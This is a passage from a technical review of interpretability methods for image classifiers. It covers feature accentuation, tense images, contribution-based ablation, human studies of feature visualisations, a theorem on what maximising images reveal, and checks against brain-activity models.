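The first image contains what the unit responds to and the second contains the opposite, but the change is the same for both. The attributions differ, because only the first image has a pixel that supports the response.

In a deep network the change depends on the photograph, but it is no more reliable as a sign that the feature was present. A photograph will hardly change if it already shows the feature as well as any similar image could, while an unrelated one may change a great deal.

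*Feature Accentuation* therefore uses an attribution map as a mask to hide the changes wherever the original photograph did not support the unit's activation. It scales the map by attribution values from many natural images, so the mask can hide the whole picture if the feature is absent. For the school bus, a good mask would hide most of the change.

The paper does not favour any particular attribution method, but the choice matters. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces pictures that barely depend on the chosen class. It would mark the iguana for "school bus" too, so the mask would reinforce the false impression it is meant to prevent.

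### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

A unit may be silent on a blank patch of wall because nothing there is relevant to it, or on a complicated scene because the scene contains both something that excites it and something else that inhibits it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case, in which negative weights prevent a false response.

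The images that excite a unit most are considered more informative than those that inhibit it most. Because of the rectifier, the network gains nothing from making a negative sum more negative. In higher layers, the most inhibiting images also seem to have no visible relation to the most exciting ones. In an experiment, people learned to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later layers.

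To find the tense images, they give each activation *h*ᵢ in an earlier layer the value

*S*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × ∂*s*/∂*h*ᵢ,

where *s* is the unit's sum before the rectifier. They add up the positive and negative values separately. For example, totals of +6 and −6.1 leave a sum of −0.1. The unit is silent, as it would be for a blank wall, but the two totals show that strong influences have cancelled out. The method assumes that the values add up to roughly the unit's sum. Hamblin and colleagues found that such totals tracked class scores closely at most internal layers but poorly at the pixels, so they compute them at internal layers.

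One example is a GoogLeNet unit that detects curves. A curve in one orientation excites it, and a curve facing the other way inhibits it. In some tense images the two curves are in different places, so a map that shows excitation in red and inhibition in blue is enough to explain why the unit is silent.

In other images, excitation and inhibition come from the same place. The map can show that both occur there, but not what excites the unit and what inhibits it. For these images, Hamblin and colleagues synthesise two pictures, one exaggerating the earlier activations that excite the unit and the other exaggerating those that inhibit it. The synthesis can start from noise or from the photograph.

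Cancellation can occur even when the image contains nothing relevant to the unit. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. An unrelated feature may then slightly excite the unit, and negative weights may serve only to cancel this interference. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that such an image would look tense by their measure and could mislead anyone who tried to interpret it.

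### How a unit computes its response, and whether it matters

To learn how a unit computes its response, researchers have to look at its weights, because neither a saliency map nor a synthesised image shows this. For a unit above the first layer, the largest positive and negative weights show which earlier units excite and inhibit it. Interpreting these weights requires some idea of what the earlier units respond to, so researchers usually label those units with dataset examples or images synthesised by inversion.

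A unit can also respond strongly to something without affecting the network's answer. Researchers can test for an effect directly by *ablation*, which means setting the unit to zero, as Oikarinen and Weng did with the channels of a ResNet-50. But if two units do the same job, removing either one may change the answer very little, so researchers may need to remove groups of units, and there are too many possible groups to try them all.

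Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, present a method for choosing the groups. They distinguish a unit's activation from its *contribution*, which also takes into account the unit's effect on the output. The simplest estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit:

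| | Activation | Gradient of the class score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Unit 1 is more active but counts against the class, while unit 2 supports it. A map or a feature visualisation for unit 1 could be accurate and still mislead readers about its role in the decision.

For their main analysis, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of this simple product. They calculated how much every channel in selected layers of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. They then used a sparse autoencoder to group channels that tended to contribute together.

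The groups predicted the effects of ablation well. For the category "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most relevant groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that category but had little effect on others. A network with only those channels could recognise little except black widows. Across ImageNet's categories, groups based on contributions worked better in these tests than groups based on activations.

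The ablation results are more convincing evidence of cause and effect, because contributions are attribution values and depend on the method used to compute them. Ablation was less effective on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks, but contributions still gave better results than activations on the transformer.

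## How well synthesised images explain responses to natural ones

Inversion, like a saliency map, should help people predict how a unit responds to images they have not tried. Anyone can check that a synthesised image activates its unit by feeding the image back into the network. It is harder to tell whether looking at the image teaches people how the unit responds to photographs, and several teams have tested this with human participants.

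### Guessing which photograph activates a unit more

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants pairs of ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair was among those that activate a certain GoogLeNet channel most, and the other was among those that activate it least. Participants had to pick the one with the higher activation. To help them, the screen also showed reference images for the channel, which were either other photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

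| Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with high and nine with low activation (10 participants) | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment (23 participants) | 72% | 91% |
| A single image with high activation (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthesised images therefore helped, but photographs helped more. This was true in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and even for channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more.

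The task suits photographs, though, because the references and the two options come from the same collection. One GoogLeNet unit seems to respond to stripes, but its dataset examples show baseballs. A participant who sees nine baseballs will correctly choose a tenth without thinking of stripes. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a network is to explain how it behaves on natural inputs. That is a fair answer if "detects" means "correlates with in the data", but the task doesn't test the main advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for synthesis, which is separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

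Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers. With photographs as references, people scored about 80%, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Scores were lower with synthesised images in every network for which the study compared the two. Synthesised images helped significantly more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far better.

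The experimenters then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the two options from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of from the extremes. They kept the references the same. Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, so this result counts against dataset examples too.

One possible reason is that a unit's moderate activations come from different things than its strongest ones, as in the ResNet-50 channel that responds most to skiing and less strongly to dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this explanation because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tails off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. But the distribution could also be smooth if the content of the images changed gradually as activation fell, so their check doesn't rule the explanation out.

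### Guessing which part of a photograph matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed an earlier experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, to give synthesised images a better chance of proving useful. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how the response changes when part of an image is hidden. Dataset examples cannot easily show whether a unit responds to dog eyes or to dog faces, but a synthesised image might.

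The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90×90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image:

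| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the references helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well and had good reason to try hard, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. A simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, without using the references, scored 63%.

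Photographs therefore lost their clear lead from the first task, which fits the idea that part of that lead came from matching things that merely accompany the pattern. But synthesised images didn't gain a lead either, although they should have in this situation.

The occlusion task, however, tests whether participants can locate what the unit responds to. The experimenters found the two positions by trying the square all over the photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus did, so an occlusion map would be enough to answer every question correctly, even though it does not show what the unit detects. A participant instead has to work out the pattern from the references, find it in the photograph and judge which square hides more of it. Someone who has understood the pattern can still fail at the last step, especially if the pattern is spread across the image. A square that covers grass also hides both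 its colour and its texture, so the task cannot show whether the participant knows which one matters.

Accuracy also varied greatly between channels. People found one channel easy, apparently because it responds to yellow next to black, but did little better than chance on most of the others. They tended to be more accurate when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), 377 people did two tasks with features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. In one task they predicted where a feature would be active in a new image, and in the other they described what the feature represents. The two tasks ranked the six networks similarly. This result compares whole networks, so it doesn't show whether a person who can locate a particular feature can also describe it.

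### Newer visualisations

The tasks above all used images made with the *Feature Visualization* method, and later methods might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion experiment with 174 people that included MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. The kind of visualisation significantly affected how often people chose correctly. But the experiment covered only units in the output layer, which each stand for a named category, so a participant who recognises the category can use what they already know about it.

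Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the statistics of real images, on 42 people. For nine internal units of a ResNet-50, people answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier parameterisation. This is encouraging for VITAL, but nine units is a very small sample. The 87% score for Fourier parameterisation, the older method, also suggests that these questions were much easier than those in the 2021 experiment. No group in the reported comparison saw photographs, so the results do not show whether VITAL now works as well as dataset examples.

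### Explaining an untypical response

Dataset examples should be least helpful when an image activates a unit for an unusual reason. *Feature Accentuation* tests such cases using 50 units in one of GoogLeNet's later layers.

For each unit, the researchers chose a patch to explain from the 1,000 image patches that activated it most. They picked the one that the layer represented most differently from the top example. They then found two other patches that the layer represented much like the chosen one, only one of which activated the unit, and asked participants which it was. About a hundred people saw an accentuated version of the chosen patch, in which the program had exaggerated whatever activates the unit. A second group of about the same size saw the unit's top dataset example, and a third saw no explanation.

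Answers were correct 58.4% of the time with the accentuated patch, 55.9% with the dataset example and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but it gives standard errors of about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between accentuation and the dataset example. The researchers also deliberately chose patches that differed from the dataset example, which put it at a disadvantage. At most, accentuation may help a little with responses that the usual examples do not cover. The experiment had no group with ordinary synthesised images.

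*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a larger test of a related idea, with a language model in place of people. The model predicts which of two images activates a feature more, for 5,000 pairs per combination of dataset and network. In some conditions it is given only the feature's top images, with the active patches marked. In others it is also given reconstructions of those images with the feature amplified and suppressed. Comparing these conditions can show whether the reconstructions improve the model's predictions.

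### The path through the network

To find out why synthesised images don't help more, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network in *Don't trust your eyes*. They argued that if a synthesised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as the photographs do on the way to the "cat" score.

They tested this on an ordinary GoogLeNet. They used class scores because, unlike with internal units, there is no doubt about which photographs each one is supposed to respond to. For ten random categories, they synthesised ten images each with the *Feature Visualization* method. They then went through the network layer by layer and compared the activations that different images produced, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order from weakest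 to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They rescaled the results so that

- 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same category, and
- 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different categories.

Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, showed the same pattern.

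Low similarity between the responses to synthesised and natural images would be harmless in the earliest layers, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues are more concerned about the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

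*Feature Accentuation* responds with an experiment on 1,751 photographs from 50 categories, all of which GoogLeNet had classified correctly. The researchers accentuated each photograph towards its own category, then measured the Pearson correlation between the activations for the accentuated image and those for photographs of the same category, excluding the original. Ordinary synthesised images again correlated poorly with the photographs. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs, on average, than the photographs did with one another, so the paper calls them "super-natural".

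The image's activations depended on the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to the original photograph in an early layer. Without the penalty, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary synthesised images. With a very strong penalty, they stayed close to those of natural images in the early layers but became less typical of the category in the later ones.

The reply shows that an image can be optimised without taking an unusual path through the network. It is less clear that a natural path makes the image a better explanation. Accentuation starts with a photograph of the right category, so much of the similarity is there from the beginning. An unaltered photograph of a baseball would also do well on this test, because it takes a natural path, but it wouldn't show whether the unit responds to the ball or to the stripes.

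### Wrong about the unit, or only an extreme input?

A synthesised image can take an unusual path for two quite different reasons, which small examples make easier to see.

In the first example, the image shows something that can activate the unit but plays no part in its response to photographs, so it would mislead anyone who used it to explain that response. Suppose every photograph activates the four-pixel unit *f* from earlier through brightness on the left, and none through a step from bright to dark on the right. A photograph like (2, 2, 0, 0) gives first-layer outputs of 3 and 0. If the search happens to find the step, its image gives outputs of 0 and about 3.2, so the rank correlation between the two pairs of outputs is −1.

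In the second example, the image shows exactly what the unit responds to in photographs but lacks everything that usually comes with it. Suppose that a "dog" score adds up the activations of a snout unit and an ear unit and ignores two others, for grass and sky:

| Earlier unit | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Synthesised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Ear | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Grass | 6 | 6 | 1 |
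| Sky | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The two photographs have a rank correlation of 1, since grass ranks first and ears last in both. The synthesised image has a rank correlation of −0.6 with each photograph, although it contains the two features that matter.

The path test gives both images a low score because it counts every unit in a layer equally, whether or not it affects the score in question. Multiplying each activation by its weight first would separate the two cases, raising the correlation to 1 for the dog and leaving it at −1 for *f*. The test also compares activations position by position. This probably favours photographs, because they tend to have the object near the centre, while synthesised images often repeat a pattern everywhere.

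Stronger activations alone cannot explain the low scores. Doubling all the activations in a layer leaves their order unchanged, so a synthesised image that only scaled up a photograph's activations would still score well.

Missing backgrounds are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. An image containing only the right features should be easy for the network to classify, yet ResNet-50 misclassified most of the MACO and Fourier images that Görgün and colleagues made from its class scores. It classified one MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" as its second choice. The search raises one score without keeping the others down, so irrelevant patterns can appear in the image. In a two-dimensional map of ResNet-50's last hidden layer, photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters, while the Fourier images for all five breeds fell in a single spot away from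 those clusters.

An unusual path is therefore a reason to distrust predictions about photographs, but only tests with edited photographs can show whether the visualisation misrepresents the unit.

### How much a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a feature visualisation is guaranteed to support predictions. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. A user can then apply any rule to predict *f* for other images.

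The user can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for broad classes of functions. For any rule and any function in such a class, another function in the class has the same visualisation but makes the rule wrong by at least half the range.

Two units with two pixels each show how this happens:

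*P*(*x*) = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1(1 − *x*₂) and *Q*(*x*) = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9(1 − *x*₂).

| Image | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the highest for both | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the lowest for both | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*P* depends mostly on the left pixel and *Q* mostly on the right one, but they have the same best and worst images. Someone who knows only those images cannot tell whether (1, 1) will produce a high or low activation. They could tell from the signed gradients, which are (0.9, −0.1) for *P* and (0.1, −0.9) for *Q*.

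How much the user can predict depends on what they know about the function beforehand:

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict the activation? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| There is a known limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
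| It is linear plus a constant, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Saliency maps have the same limitation, except that they describe a unit at one image instead of at its extremes.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, it concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces units like the counterexamples, although they note that the counterexamples are simple functions. Second, it requires predictions for every possible image, including static, while users mostly care about photographs. Third, it assumes that the user sees only the true extremes, but real methods add a prior. With a penalty on the squared length of the image, the search for *P* and *Q* would give pictures proportional to their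 weights, which are easy to tell apart. Such a prior does not make predictions reliable for functions in general, because a complicated function can still take any value far from the picture.

The experiments with people are consistent with the theorem. People's guesses evidently work to some extent for the units that a network happens to have. The theorem implies only that the same guesses would fail for other possible units, and the visualisation does not show which kind of unit the user is looking at.

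Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they ran activation maximisation from photographs that strongly activate each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction. People had done somewhat better on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36). But their accuracy had no relation to a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

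"Don't Trust Your Eyes" (Geirhos et al., 2023) shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead while its answers for ordinary photographs hardly change. The paper recommends using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples.

### Checks against the brain

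Neuroscientists can independently check the results of activation maximisation. They train a network to predict how a neuron responds to images, synthesise the image with the highest predicted response, and show it to the animal. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) cites two 2019 studies in which the synthesised images drove the recorded neurons, one by Walker and colleagues on mice and one by Bashivan and colleagues on macaques.

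This matters because the search did not use the living neuron. If activation maximisation found only quirks of the network, the neuron would be unlikely to respond. A unit in an image classifier has no such outside check, because the same network is used to guide the search and confirm the result. The animal experiments test only whether the image activates the neuron, not whether a person who looks at the image can predict the neuron's responses to other images. Synthesised images did poorly on that second test in the experiments with people.

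Bladon and Bent's own test has a different advantage, in that the right answers are largely known. They used TRIBE v2, a model that predicts scanner-measured brain activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. For each of seven visual regions, they synthesised still images that raised the predicted activity there above the average elsewhere. They used five random starting points for each region, the same settings throughout, and no learned image generator.

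| Region | What neuroscientists know it responds to | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V4 | Small edges in V1, then larger and more complex shapes | Small edges, then larger and more organised patterns |
| MT | Motion | Streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines |

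Most of these match well, and the streaks are striking because the images were still. But Bladon and Bent judged the images themselves and knew what each region should prefer. They also replaced one of the face images in the grid of results with the clearest face their program had produced. The last row is a warning for anyone who studies units whose preferences are unknown. Bladon and Bent decline to interpret the lines as scenes, and someone who had only these images would probably conclude that the region responds to lines.

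The best synthesised image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A colour version reached 0.343, but a tinted, fine-grained texture over the face made it look less natural. The image with the highest activation was not always the most face-like of the five, so activation is a poor guide to which image best represents what a region prefers. Bladon and Bent compared the synthesised face with only one photograph and did not show it to anyone in a scanner, so the fourfold difference is still an untested prediction about the brain.
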